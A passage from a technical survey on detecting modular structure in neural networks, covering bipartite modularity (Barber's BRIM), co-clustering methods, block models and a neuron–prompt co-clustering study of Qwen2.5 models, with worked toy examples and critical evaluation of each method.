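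This definition is closer to what we mean by a functional module, but it is hard to estimate. Even if every unit could only be on or off, two groups of 32 units would have $2^{64}$ (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$) joint states, while MNIST has only 10,000 test images. If we estimate ordinary mutual information by counting how often each state occurs, and every image produces a different state in both groups, the estimate is $\log_2 10{,}000$, or 13.3 bits, whether or not the groups are related. Interventions allow more combinations but require a new run of the network for each one. There are also about $9 \times 10^{17}$ ways to divide 64 units into two groups of 32.

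Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, replaced the counting with a second neural network, $T$. It receives pairs of activity patterns, one from each group, and learns to maximize

$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The two patterns in a real pair come from the same moment, while shuffling combines patterns from different moments. If the groups are independent, $T$ can't distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, so the estimate is about 0. The more the groups depend on each other, the higher the estimate can get.

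Tomoda and colleagues used this estimate to create modules rather than find them. Before training, they divided a recurrent network (one whose activity feeds back into itself) into two halves. They then penalized mutual information between the halves during training. The network had to remember two independent on-off settings, and it learned to do so in all 20 runs, with and without the penalty. The penalty raised the average $Q$ of the two halves, calculated from absolute correlations, from −0.02 to 0.30. The maximum for two groups is 0.5.

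In 10 of the 20 runs, however, the weights formed no clear modules. In one that Tomoda and colleagues examined, one half handled both settings while the other carried mostly noise. This satisfies the penalty because a group that carries no information can't share any. Like the copies that dropout produced, it scores well without dividing the labor. The penalty also measures mutual information without interventions, so it would penalize groups that merely respond to related inputs. Extending the method to more than two groups, or to groups not chosen in advance, remains future work.

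### Modules that span several layers

Lange and colleagues grouped the units in each layer separately. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, looked for modules that span a whole network. They used reinforcement learning to train small networks to navigate grids. A penalty on weights between distant units encouraged separate pathways to form.

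Louvain, run on the weights, often failed to recover these pathways, even when they were visible in a drawing of the network. The usual null model allows a link between any two nodes, but a layered network has links only between neighboring layers. A module that spans several layers therefore looks too sparse, and Louvain splits it. Inputs linked to many units also lead Louvain to form groups that cover only one layer of weights.

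Soligo and colleagues repaired the result by merging neighboring groups. They accepted a merger if it raised the sum of two scores:

- Isolation is the share of a module's total connection weight that stays inside the module, averaged over all modules.
- Correlation alignment is the adjusted Rand index between the partition of the weights and a second partition based on correlated activations.

Merging improved isolation by 16.8% and alignment by 33.7% over standard Louvain, but some improvement was guaranteed because the procedure maximizes the sum of these scores. Disabling individual modules provided more independent evidence. Setting all of a module's parameters to −50, which effectively disables it, reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network and up and down moves by 95% in another. In a less regularized network, disabling one module reduced vertical moves by 91%, but disabling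 the other reduced horizontal moves by only 42%.

The separation lowered the average success rate by 11.4% and 12.5% in two tasks with moving obstacles, and by 0.8% in a task with keys, measured at the point where modules emerged. The tasks were unusually easy to divide, because horizontal and vertical movement depend on different coordinates.

### Switching off groups together

*Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community* (Lan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called InnerSightNet on MNIST. The method groups neurons that have similar patterns of strong and weak connections to the neighboring layers, and tries every number of groups from 1 to 20. It chooses the number using a score, also called $Q$, that combines the input sensitivity measure from Lange and colleagues, the consistency of the neurons' outputs, and a variant of modularity.

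In a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, the method found 14, 15 and 10 groups, respectively. Switching off one group in the first layer reduced accuracy on the digit 3 by 32.57%, and on the digits 1 and 2 by between 5% and 6%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the group detects curves and angles that these digits share. The drop in accuracy shows that the group matters for recognizing a 3, but their explanation is a guess.

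Testing groups one at a time can miss their combined effect. A second network, which distinguished cats from dogs, was 98.7% accurate. Switching off one group in its second layer lowered accuracy to 94.2%, and switching off another lowered it to 98.1%. Switching off both lowered it to 69.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lan and colleagues conclude that the groups carry complementary information, but the result would be similar if each group could partly replace the other.

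InnerSightNet also kept only the groups that seemed important, which cut the convolutional part of the network from 224 neurons to 70 and lowered accuracy to 93.6%. Three earlier methods kept 75, 81 and 105 neurons, with accuracies of 93.4%, 93.5% and 94.2%. InnerSightNet kept the fewest neurons, but only five fewer than the next method.

### Training for separate clusters

All of these methods return groups, but the groups may still depend heavily on each other. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured this with the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters:

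$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2}$$

Unlike modularity, $C$ does not subtract the score expected by chance, so one has to fix the number of clusters, $k$, and compare the result with random clusters, which score about $1/k$.

Clustering alone did little to separate the neurons of ordinary networks into groups. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, spectral clustering into two clusters gave a $C$ of 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, four clusters gave 0.24, compared with 0.25 by chance. Golechha and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards a high $C$. They assigned neurons to clusters arbitrarily, in blocks of equal size, because a better starting division gave no lasting advantage. Two rounds of further training raised the score for four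 clusters in Pythia-70m to 0.97.

Separation made the networks easier to analyze in one respect. Golechha and colleagues searched for the smallest part of the CIFAR-10 network that could still recognize each category. These parts had 61.25% more parameters on average in a network trained without the extra term. By their count, the term acts on less than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so the connections it removes are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

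But the separated clusters did not specialize more. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network also specialized in particular categories. When Golechha and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemma language model on chemistry questions, they found hardly any specialization by question type, with or without the extra term. They suggest the clusters may be at the wrong level of detail, and that future work should look for subtasks automatically instead of choosing them beforehand.

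## Barber's bipartite modularity: grouping rows and columns together

Golechha and colleagues had to choose image categories and question types before they could check whether a cluster specialized in them. Co-clustering doesn't need predefined categories, because it groups the input samples along with the neurons. *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (Barber, 2007) extended modularity to networks with two kinds of node. Its examples were people and the events they attend, and companies and their directors, but the same score works for neurons and prompts.

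### What a projection loses

We can treat an activation matrix as a network in which every neuron and every prompt is a node, and each entry is the weight of the link between one neuron and one prompt. The network is bipartite because no link joins two neurons or two prompts. The co-activation matrix is the network's projection onto the neurons, which drops the prompts and links neurons that are active on the same prompts.

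Different activation matrices can have the same projection. Suppose one prompt activates neurons x, y and z together, and three more prompts each activate a different one of them. Now suppose instead that three prompts activate x and y, y and z, and x and z, respectively. In both cases each neuron fires on two prompts and shares one with each of the others, so the co-activation matrices are identical, including the diagonal, even though all three neurons fire together only in the first case.

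The projection onto the prompts would distinguish the two cases. In the first, the three single-neuron prompts share no neurons, while in the second every pair of prompts shares one. *Modularity and Projection of Bipartite Networks* (Arthur, 2019) cites evidence that the two projections together preserve much of the original network.

### A chance term for two kinds of node

Let $k_i$ be the sum of neuron $i$'s row, $d_j$ the sum of prompt $j$'s column, and $m$ the sum of the whole matrix. In a bipartite network, a neuron's loose ends can join only the $m$ loose ends that belong to prompts, whereas in the configuration model they could join any others. Prompt $j$ has $d_j$ of those $m$ loose ends, so the expected weight between neuron $i$ and prompt $j$ is $k_i d_j/m$.

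Barber gets the same term by requiring expected degrees to equal actual ones, as Newman did for ordinary networks. The score is then

$$Q_B = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{\substack{\text{neuron } i \text{ and prompt } j\\ \text{in the same module}}} \left( A_{ij} - \frac{k_i d_j}{m} \right)$$

The sum includes only pairs of a neuron and a prompt. Two neurons in the same module contribute nothing as a pair, and they end up together only because grouping each of them with the same prompts increases the modularity.

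We could also apply ordinary modularity to the bipartite network and ignore the two kinds. Its chance term would expect only half the correct weight between a neuron and a prompt, and would expect links between neurons, where none can exist. Writing both scores group by group shows how much this matters. If $L_c$ is the weight inside module $c$, and $K_c$ and $D_c$ are the totals of its neurons and its prompts, then

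$$Q_B = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \frac{K_c D_c}{m^2} \right] \quad\text{and}\quad Q = Q_B - \sum_c \frac{(K_c - D_c)^2}{4m^2}$$

Ordinary modularity thus equals Barber's score minus a penalty for modules whose neurons and prompts have different totals. The penalty is small when these totals are close. This may be why Arthur found partitions with essentially the same $Q_B$ on some artificial networks, whichever of the two scores Louvain maximized.

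### The five neurons again

In the toy example, $m$ is 12, every prompt has a total of 3, neurons a to d have totals of 2, and e has a total of 4. The expected value is $2 \times 3/12 = 0.5$ for a on any prompt, and $4 \times 3/12 = 1$ for e. Subtracting the expected values from the actual ones gives

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
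| c, d | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b form a module with prompts 1 and 2, and c and d form another with prompts 3 and 4, the eight positive entries in these blocks add up to 4, so $Q_B = 4/12 = 1/3$. Neuron e adds zero to any module, so the score is 1/3 whether e is placed in one of these modules or in its own.

Ordinary modularity produced this kind of tie on the co-activation matrix only with the diagonal kept. Barber's score has no diagonal to keep or drop. A search must still assign e to a module, and its output doesn't show that the choice is arbitrary. To find such ties, one would have to compare each neuron's score for its own module with its scores for the others.

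The tie also depends on the prompts having equal totals. Suppose an always-on neuron has an activation of exactly 1 on every prompt, but some prompts activate more of the other neurons. The chance term for this neuron is then larger on prompts with higher totals. On a prompt whose total is 20% above average, the chance term is 1.2, so the actual activation of 1 is below the chance level. The neuron will tend to join a module of prompts with low totals, even though its own activation never changes.

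### BRIM

To maximize the score, Barber proposed an algorithm called BRIM, for "bipartite, recursively induced modules":

1. Assign the prompts to modules, for example at random.
2. Keep the prompts where they are. For each neuron, add up $A_{ij} - k_i d_j/m$ over the prompts in each module, and assign the neuron to the module with the highest sum.
3. Keep the neurons where they are and assign each prompt in the same way.
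4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $Q_B$ stops rising.

Suppose we start the toy example with prompt 1 in module A and the other three in module B. Neurons a and b each score 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so they go to A. Neurons c and d go to B, which makes $Q_B$ 1/6. In step 3, prompt 2 scores 1 for A and −1 for B, so it moves to A. This raises $Q_B$ to 1/3, and another round changes nothing.

$Q_B$ never decreases during this process. With the prompts fixed, a neuron's contribution doesn't depend on where the other neurons go. Choosing the best group for each neuron, which may be its current one, therefore gives the best assignment for all of them together. Louvain can't choose groups independently like this on an ordinary network, because moving one node changes what its neighbors would gain by moving.

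But BRIM only guarantees a local maximum. When it stops, reassigning the neurons alone or the prompts alone cannot raise $Q_B$, although reassigning both might. If we start the toy example with prompts 1 and 3 in A and prompts 2 and 4 in B, every neuron scores 0 for both modules. If ties go to A, all five neurons join A. Each prompt then scores 0 for both modules, and BRIM stops with $Q_B = 0$.

### Southern women and Scottish firms

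Barber tested BRIM on a network that sociologists have used as a benchmark for decades. Its data come from the 1930s, when ethnographers recorded which of 18 women in and around Natchez, Mississippi, attended which of 14 social events. Barber compared BRIM's best division of the women with several others, assigning the events to the best modules for each division.

| Division of the women | Groups | $Q_B$ | Normalized mutual information with BRIM's best |
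|---|---|---|---|
| BRIM's best | 4 | 0.346 | 1 |
| Signs of the leading singular vectors | 2 | 0.321 | 0.57 |
| The ethnographers' own groups | 2 | 0.311 or 0.318 | 0.45 |
| Newman's eigenvector method on the projection | 2 | 0.219 | 0.28 |

(Singular vectors are the counterpart of eigenvectors for a rectangular matrix. They come in pairs, with one vector for the rows and one for the columns. The ethnographers placed one woman in both groups, so their division has two scores.)

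None of 500,000 random starts scored above 0.346, so it is probably the maximum. The division found on the projection scored much lower on the bipartite network. BRIM's best division of the women did even worse on the projection, where its ordinary $Q$ was negative, lower than the score for putting all 18 in one group.

This is weaker evidence against projecting than it seems, because Barber's projection was unweighted. It linked two women if they had attended any event together, and since some events drew most of the women, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else. In *Module identification in bipartite and directed networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2007) also tried a projection weighted by the number of shared events. With those weights, ordinary modularity recovered the ethnographers' two groups except for one woman. The unweighted projection did worse because it discarded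 the counts, which a co-activation matrix keeps unless someone replaces them with zeros and ones.

They found the same pattern in artificial networks of 128 people who belonged to four groups and formed teams of 14. The weighted projection did as well as their own bipartite score. The unweighted projection did much worse, and recording more teams made it less informative, because eventually every pair of people had been on some team together. Likewise, a network that links two neurons whenever they share at least one prompt would become useless as the number of prompts grows.

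Barber's second case was a network of Scottish firms in 1904–5 and the directors who sat on more than one board. Its largest connected part had 86 firms and 131 directors. It could have at most 86 modules, since a module needs nodes of both kinds to add to $Q_B$. BRIM doesn't choose the number of modules, and allowing as many as possible led the search to poor local maxima, though in principle it should never hurt because BRIM can leave some empty. Starting with every director in a separate module gave a $Q_B$ of only 0.566, and the best solutions came from runs that allowed fewer than 30 modules.

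Barber therefore added a search for the number of modules. The search starts with a single module and keeps doubling the number, each time moving half of the nodes at random into the new modules and running BRIM again. Once $Q_B$ drops, it narrows down the best number by repeatedly halving the interval. Two of three such runs on the Scottish firms reached a higher $Q_B$ than any of a much larger number of runs with a fixed limit on the number of modules. They found about 20 modules. Barber expects $Q_B$ to have a resolution limit like that of ordinary modularity.

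### Rewiring before projecting

Sometimes only the neurons need grouping, or the available software only handles ordinary networks. Arthur keeps the projection for such cases but changes its chance term. Ordinary modularity rewires the links of the projection, which could produce networks that no set of prompts would give. Arthur instead rewires the bipartite network and then projects it. The expected number of prompts that neurons $i$ and $l$ share is then

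$$\sum_j \frac{k_i d_j}{m}\cdot\frac{k_l d_j}{m} = k_i k_l\,\frac{\sum_j d_j^2}{m^2}$$

The entries of the co-activation matrix $C$, with its diagonal, add up to $\sum_j d_j^2$. Dividing by this total gives Arthur's projected modularity:

$$Q_P = \sum_{i,l \text{ in the same group}} \left( \frac{C_{il}}{\sum_j d_j^2} - \frac{k_i k_l}{m^2} \right)$$

This accounts for prompts on which many neurons fire. Suppose two neurons each fire on 10 of 100 prompts. If all the prompts activate equally many neurons, we expect the two to share one prompt by chance. If half of the prompts activate 30 neurons and the other half 10, the expected number rises to 1.25, because both neurons are more likely to fire on the prompts that activate 30. When all prompts have the same total, $Q_P$ equals ordinary modularity with the diagonal kept. The toy example's score is therefore 2/9 whether or not e joins a pair.

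The bipartite score of Guimerà and colleagues also groups one side at a time and is nearly the same, but it leaves out the pairing of each node with itself. The expected number of prompts shared by e and a is therefore 1.33 instead of 2. As a result, the toy example scores 1/3 with e in one of the pairs and 2/9 with e alone, so putting e in a pair scores higher, as it does under ordinary modularity without the diagonal. The null model is meant for networks where each node has only a small share of the links, but e has a third of them.

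Arthur compared the scores on artificial networks with four planted groups, varying the share of links placed without regard to the groups. As this share grew, the score of the planted groups fell steadily, while the partitions that the searches returned kept high scores. These partitions scored higher than the planted groups despite being wrong. This happened with both $Q_B$ and $Q_P$, so a better chance term doesn't solve the problem. Two nodes in the same detected group usually did belong together, and most of the errors came from splitting planted groups into pieces, especially when nodes had few links.

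When the number of links per node varied only moderately, clustering the bipartite network recovered the planted groups about as well as clustering its projection. Replacing ordinary modularity with $Q_B$ or $Q_P$ also made little difference.

Larger differences appeared when a few nodes had very many links. Based on the experiments, Arthur recommends avoiding the projection if the nodes it removes have fewer such hubs than the nodes it keeps, and using it otherwise. But the explanation offered is that the projection links all the neighbors of a removed hub to each other, which hides the groups. That would imply the opposite rule. Until someone resolves this, it seems safer to try both with and without the projection.

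Arthur's first choice is to group each side separately with $Q_P$ and then match the two sets of groups to maximize $Q_B$. In the networks with hubs, this method agreed best overall with the planted groups, because it split those groups less. On three larger real networks, all the methods found partitions with a $Q_P$ above 0.8, but the partitions could differ considerably. In the network of scientists and their papers, the normalized mutual information between two of the partitions was only 0.67.

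### Documents and words

Text researchers arrived at the same score while working on a different problem. They had long used tables of how often each word occurs in each document, and wanted to group documents together with their typical words. *Co-clustering Document-term Matrices by Direct Maximization of Graph Modularity* (Ailem, Role and Nadif, 2015) introduced an algorithm called Coclus for this, and *CoClust* (Role, Morbieu and Nadif, 2019) describes the software that includes it. Coclus maximizes Barber's formula with word counts as weights, alternating between documents and words as BRIM does. The user sets the number of modules. *Graph Modularity Maximization as an Effective Method for Co-clustering Text Data* (Ailem et al., 2016) proposes choosing the number with the highest modularity. On 475 abstracts from four fields of computer science, this method correctly chose four modules.

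The main older method is spectral co-clustering. *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning* (Dhillon, 2001) bases it on the second pair of singular vectors of a scaled table. The scaling divides each entry by $\sqrt{k_i d_j}$, so that long documents and common words don't dominate. The first pair of singular vectors depends only on the totals $k_i$ and $d_j$, so it contains no information about groups. The second pair gives every document and every word a number, and the method groups those with similar numbers. In the toy example, a and b would get positive numbers, c and d negative ones, and e exactly zero.

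If we scale Barber's differences, $A_{ij} - k_i d_j/m$, the way Dhillon's method scales $A_{ij}$, the subtraction removes the uninformative first pair of singular vectors and leaves the others unchanged. Dhillon's method therefore uses the same information as a spectral search for high modularity, apart from the scaling, which favors groups of similar size.

Role and colleagues compared the methods on eight collections of documents with known topics, and told each method how many topics there were. Direct maximization of modularity agreed better with the topics than Dhillon's method on seven of the eight. On a collection of Reuters news stories, its normalized mutual information was 0.47, compared with 0.01 for Dhillon's method. Dhillon's method scored higher on the computer science abstracts, 0.70 to 0.62. It was also far faster, taking two seconds on the largest collection, with about 20,000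 documents and 44,000 words, while maximizing modularity took six minutes. The comparison covers only the documents, since the words have no known groups.

### One group of prompts for each group of neurons

All these modularity methods that group both rows and columns pair each group of rows with exactly one group of columns. This makes the modules easy to interpret. When the rows are documents and the columns are words, for example, each group of documents comes with one list of words. But in a neural network, a group of neurons may be active on several kinds of prompt, and a prompt may need several groups of neurons.

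For example, suppose that two neurons respond to French and two others to arithmetic, and that we have three prompts.

| | French story | English arithmetic | French arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| French neurons | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Arithmetic neurons | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third prompt uses both groups, so its expected activations equal its actual ones, as they did for neuron e. $Q_B$ is therefore 0.25 whether this prompt joins the French module, joins the arithmetic module or stands alone, and it doesn't reflect that the prompt belongs with both.

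Guimerà and colleagues avoid the restriction by grouping one side at a time. They argue that two people who often work in the same teams belong together whether or not those teams form a group. But this approach doesn't show which groups of neurons go with which groups of prompts, so someone has to work that out afterwards.

Block models keep that link without forcing the groups into pairs. Larremore, Clauset and Jacobs (2014), in *Efficiently inferring community structure in bipartite networks*, adapted the stochastic block model to two kinds of node. The numbers of row groups and column groups can differ, and any row group can connect to any column group. The version that corrects for degree looks for the groups that maximize

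$$\sum_{r,s} m_{rs} \ln \frac{m_{rs}}{\kappa_r \kappa_s}$$

where $m_{rs}$ is the number of links between row group $r$ and column group $s$, and $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_s$ are the groups' total degrees. Multiplying the fraction by $m$ only adds a constant to the sum, and it turns the fraction into the actual number of links divided by $\kappa_r\kappa_s/m$, the number that Barber's null model expects. The two methods thus share an idea of chance. Barber's score counts only the blocks in which a row group meets its own column group, whereas the block model uses every block.

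With the constant included, dividing the sum by $m$ gives the mutual information between a link's row group and its column group. For the three prompts above, this is 0.50 bits if the French arithmetic prompt has its own group and 0.31 bits if it joins one of the others. The block model therefore gives that prompt its own group, with links to both groups of neurons. CoClust also includes a method that maximizes this mutual information. On seven of the eight collections, its groups matched the known topics better than those found by modularity, as measured by normalized mutual information.

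Larremore and colleagues tested a similar network with 700 nodes of one kind in two equal groups and 300 of the other kind in three groups, the third of which connected equally to both groups of the first kind. Projecting the network onto the 700 nodes linked their two groups to each other through this third group. On the projection, block models recovered none of the structure, and maximizing modularity recovered part of it, with very uneven results. The bipartite model recovered the groups reliably once the planted pattern made up more than about a third of the mixture of pattern and noise. In an easier network of four separate parts, the projection was enough to recover the groups.

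They compare the troublesome third group to words like "up" and "which" that appear in documents on every topic and that researchers usually delete before projecting. The equivalent would be always-on neurons if we grouped prompts by the neurons they share, and prompts that activate almost every neuron if we grouped neurons.

Specifying each node's type also helps in practice. Larremore and colleagues fitted an ordinary block model to a network of 297 malaria genes and the 806 fragments they share. In all but 8 of 2,000 runs, the model mixed genes and fragments in the same group.

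### Choosing both numbers of groups

The method of Larremore and colleagues requires the user to set the numbers of row and column groups. *Community Detection in Bipartite Networks with Stochastic Blockmodels* (Yen and Larremore, 2020) describes a method that chooses both numbers automatically, using the same kind of penalty for extra groups as Peixoto's version for ordinary networks.

In one test, they used a network of 10,000 nodes and planted 4 groups among the nodes of one kind and 15 among the nodes of the other. Their method recovered these groups at higher levels of noise than a general block model did. The general model tended to return similar numbers of groups on both sides. Near the noise level where the pattern disappeared, however, their method found more groups than they had planted.

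Real networks can also have very different numbers of groups on the two sides. For 63 Wikipedia articles and their 3,140 words, the method found 22 groups of articles and 206 groups of words, which a one-to-one pairing couldn't represent. On the Southern women network, it returned one group of women and one group of events. By this standard, the data don't justify dividing the women at all, although Barber found four modules in the network and most other studies found two. Maximizing $Q_B$ doesn't by itself test whether a division is justified. The network has only 89 links, so the single-group result may reflect how little data there is as much as a lack of real groups.

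### Negative activations

Barber's chance term treats matrix entries as link counts, which cannot be negative. Role and colleagues therefore require non-negative entries for all the methods in CoClust. The activations of gated neurons, such as those in Llama 3, can be negative.

With negative entries, the row and column totals no longer measure how active a neuron or prompt is. Suppose one neuron has activations 1 and −1 on two prompts, and another has −1 and 1. The two neurons clearly respond in opposite ways, but every row and column sums to 0, so the matrix total is also 0 and the formula divides by zero. Standardizing every neuron to a mean of 0, a common first step, always causes this division by zero.

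Less extreme cases can be more misleading because the formula still returns a number. If the positive entries add up to 1,000 and the negative ones to −990, $m$ is only 10. A neuron with a total of 20 and a prompt with a total of 15 would then have an expected activation of 30, which may be far higher than any real activation.

Adding a constant to every entry removes the negative values but changes the null model. As the constant grows, the difference between an entry and its expected value approaches

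$$A_{ij} - \bar A_{i} - \bar A_{j} + \bar A$$

where the bars stand for the average of the neuron's row, of the prompt's column and of the whole matrix. The chance term then adds the effects of the neuron and the prompt instead of multiplying them. For constants in between, the result is a mixture of the two, so the groups can depend on an arbitrary number.

Taking absolute values, as Yu and colleagues do, gives valid totals but treats two prompts as alike even if they drive a neuron strongly in opposite directions. Another option is to give each neuron two rows, one for its positive activations and one for the size of its negative ones. This doubles the number of rows but lets a neuron's positive and negative sides join different modules, which makes sense if they push the model's output in opposite directions.

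## Grouping neurons and samples together in Qwen2.5

In a March 2026 study, Yu and colleagues standardized every neuron's activations to a mean of zero. Barber's formula cannot handle such data, so they needed another objective. Like Barber, they grouped neurons and prompts at the same time and paired each group of neurons with one group of prompts.

They studied three models from Qwen2.5, a family that Alibaba released in 2024. The models have about 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 250,880, 396,288 and 530,432 feedforward neurons. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), which describes models with the same architecture, lists 28 layers of 18,944 neurons for the 7B size. With 7,000 prompts, the activation matrix of the largest model has 3.7 billion entries, while a co-activation matrix would have to cover 141 billion pairs of neurons.

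The prompts came from Infinity-Instruct, a public collection of instructions for chatbots. Yu and colleagues kept only prompts that clearly belonged to one of seven categories: coding, math, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They drew 1,200 from each, used 7,000 of the total to find modules and set aside the other 1,400 for testing.

### Turning activations into z-scores

For each neuron and prompt, Yu and colleagues average the absolute value of the activation over all the prompt's tokens. They then subtract the neuron's mean over all prompts and divide by its standard deviation:

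$$A_{ij} = \frac{\bar a_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \bar a_{ij} = \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j} |a_{ijt}|$$

Here $a_{ijt}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at token $t$ of prompt $j$, and $T_j$ is the number of tokens in that prompt. (The main text could also be read as standardizing first, but the appendix specifies this order. Its formula subtracts $\sigma_i$ instead of $\mu_i$, evidently a misprint.) A value of 2 means that the neuron's response is two standard deviations above its mean, and a value of 0 means that its response is average.

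In the toy example, neurons a and b now have the values 1, 1, −1, −1 on the four prompts, and c and d have the opposite values. Neuron e never varies, so it has no z-score. A real always-on neuron varies at least slightly, and standardizing magnifies that variation. If e's activations were 10.1, 10, 10 and 9.9, its z-scores would be 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. It would be grouped with a and b because of a 1% difference.

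### Mean activation times balance

The objective has two parts. Activation modularity is the mean z-score inside the modules' blocks of the matrix:

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}$$

where $U_k$ is the set of neurons in module $k$ and $S_k$ its set of prompts. Yu and colleagues warn that maximizing $\xi$ alone can produce one huge module and many tiny ones. They therefore multiply it by a balance score, the harmonic mean of the block sizes:

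$$B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \xi \cdot B$$

Here $K$ is the number of modules, which the user chooses. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest blocks. For example, blocks of 99 entries and 1 entry have an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 1.98.

Without e, the toy example gives the following scores.

| Partition | $\xi$ | $B$ | $\mathcal{L}$ |
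|---|---|---|---|
| a, b with prompts 1, 2; c, d with prompts 3, 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| a with prompts 1, 2; b, c, d with prompts 3, 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The lopsided partition loses twice, because b is inactive on prompts 3 and 4 and because the blocks have different sizes.

Yu and colleagues simplify by assigning each neuron and each prompt to only one module. They defend this by arguing that a module's core neurons and prompts reveal what it does, and that one can then check which other modules a neuron or prompt takes part in. They also contrast their "decoupled" modules with the heavily overlapping sets of neurons found in earlier studies. But groups in a partition cannot overlap, so the lack of overlap results from the method and is not a discovery about the models.

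### How IterD searches

Yu and colleagues maximize $\mathcal{L}$ with an algorithm called IterD, for "iterative decoupling":

1. Start with a partition from an ordinary clustering method, such as k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of $K$ centers.
2. Keep the prompts where they are. Take one neuron, calculate $\mathcal{L}$ for each module it could join, and move it to the best one immediately. Do this for every neuron in turn.
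3. Keep the neurons where they are and treat each prompt in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round changes nothing.

BRIM, Barber's algorithm, alternates between the two sides in the same way, but it can reassign all the neurons at once. IterD moves neurons one at a time because each move changes the block sizes and therefore the gain from moving the next neuron. If all the neurons moved at once, too many might end up in the same module. IterD's result can therefore depend on the order in which it moves them.

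The balance score also makes it harder to join a large module. Suppose $\xi$ is 0.445, and two modules have the same number of prompts but one has 20% more neurons. A neuron will move from the smaller to the larger module only if its mean z-score is about 0.18 higher there. Some neurons will therefore end up outside the module whose prompts activate them most.

Like BRIM, IterD can stop at a poor solution. If neurons a and c start in one group with prompts 1 and 3, and neurons b and d start in another with prompts 2 and 4, $\mathcal{L}$ is 0, while the best partition scores 4. No single move changes $\mathcal{L}$, so IterD stops unless it happens to move an item despite the tie. Starting with a reasonable clustering makes this less likely. Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much their modules depend on the starting partition.

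### Scores against five other methods

Yu and colleagues compared IterD with k-means, a faster version of k-means, agglomerative clustering, spectral clustering and Dhillon's spectral co-clustering. They tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 modules on each model, and IterD had the highest $\xi$, the highest $B$ and the highest $\mathcal{L}$ in all 12 cases. These are the results for the 7B model, with $B$ and $\mathcal{L}$ in millions:

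| $K$ | $\xi$ | $B$ | Highest possible $B$ | $\mathcal{L}$ | $\mathcal{L}$ of the best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.445 | 145.2 | 148.5 | 64.6 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 35.9 | 37.1 | 25.2 | 16.9 |
| 15 | 0.870 | 15.9 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.008 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 4.3 |

Dhillon's method was always the best of the other methods for this model. IterD's lead over k-means at $K = 20$ was much larger, 9.0 to 0.4, but almost all of it came from balance. IterD's $\xi$ was only 12% higher than k-means's, while its balance $B$ was about 18 times as high.

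None of the other methods was designed to maximize $\mathcal{L}$, so these scores do not show that their groups are worse. IterD starts from a clustering of this kind and accepts only moves that don't lower $\mathcal{L}$, which means it can't score below its starting point. Yu and colleagues also ran some of the slower methods on 10,000 cluster centers instead of all the neurons.

### Predicting a prompt's category

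A fairer comparison uses the seven categories, which none of the methods saw while forming groups. Yu and colleagues describe each prompt by $K$ numbers, its mean activation on each group of neurons. They train a simple linear classifier to predict the category from these numbers and then test it on the 1,400 prompts they had set aside. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time. For the 7B model and logistic regression, the accuracies were:

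| $K$ | K-means | Best of the five other methods | IterD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.512 | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.734 | 0.754 |
| 15 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.824 |
| 20 | 0.793 | 0.799 | 0.818 |

IterD was the most accurate method in all 24 combinations of model, number of modules and classifier. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 3 to 105 prompts out of 1,400. At $K = 15$ in the table, the lead is 46 prompts, or about two standard errors if the two methods' mistakes were independent. The consistency is encouraging, but all 24 comparisons use the same test prompts, so a chance selection of prompts that favored IterD could have affected all of them.

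The groups of neurons therefore carry information about the kind of prompt, but it is less clear that this is because they are good modules. K-means produced some very small groups at $K = 20$, and averages over few neurons are noisier, so IterD may have done better because its groups were of similar size. Comparing the groups with random groups of equal size would help to settle this, as would comparing them with the first $K$ principal components, which are the $K$ combinations of neurons that preserve the most variation.

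Yu and colleagues also compared the categories by the modules they activate. Prompts in the same category had similar activation patterns. Linguistics and translation somewhat resembled each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.168 (1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated).

### An objective without a chance term

Yu and colleagues don't discuss how their objective accounts for chance, but we can work this out from the formulas. Despite its name, activation modularity subtracts no expected value. Standardizing each neuron partly corrects for chance, because a neuron that is very active everywhere no longer has high values everywhere. But standardizing doesn't correct for prompts that excite all neurons, whereas Barber's chance term does, because it grows with the prompt's total activation.

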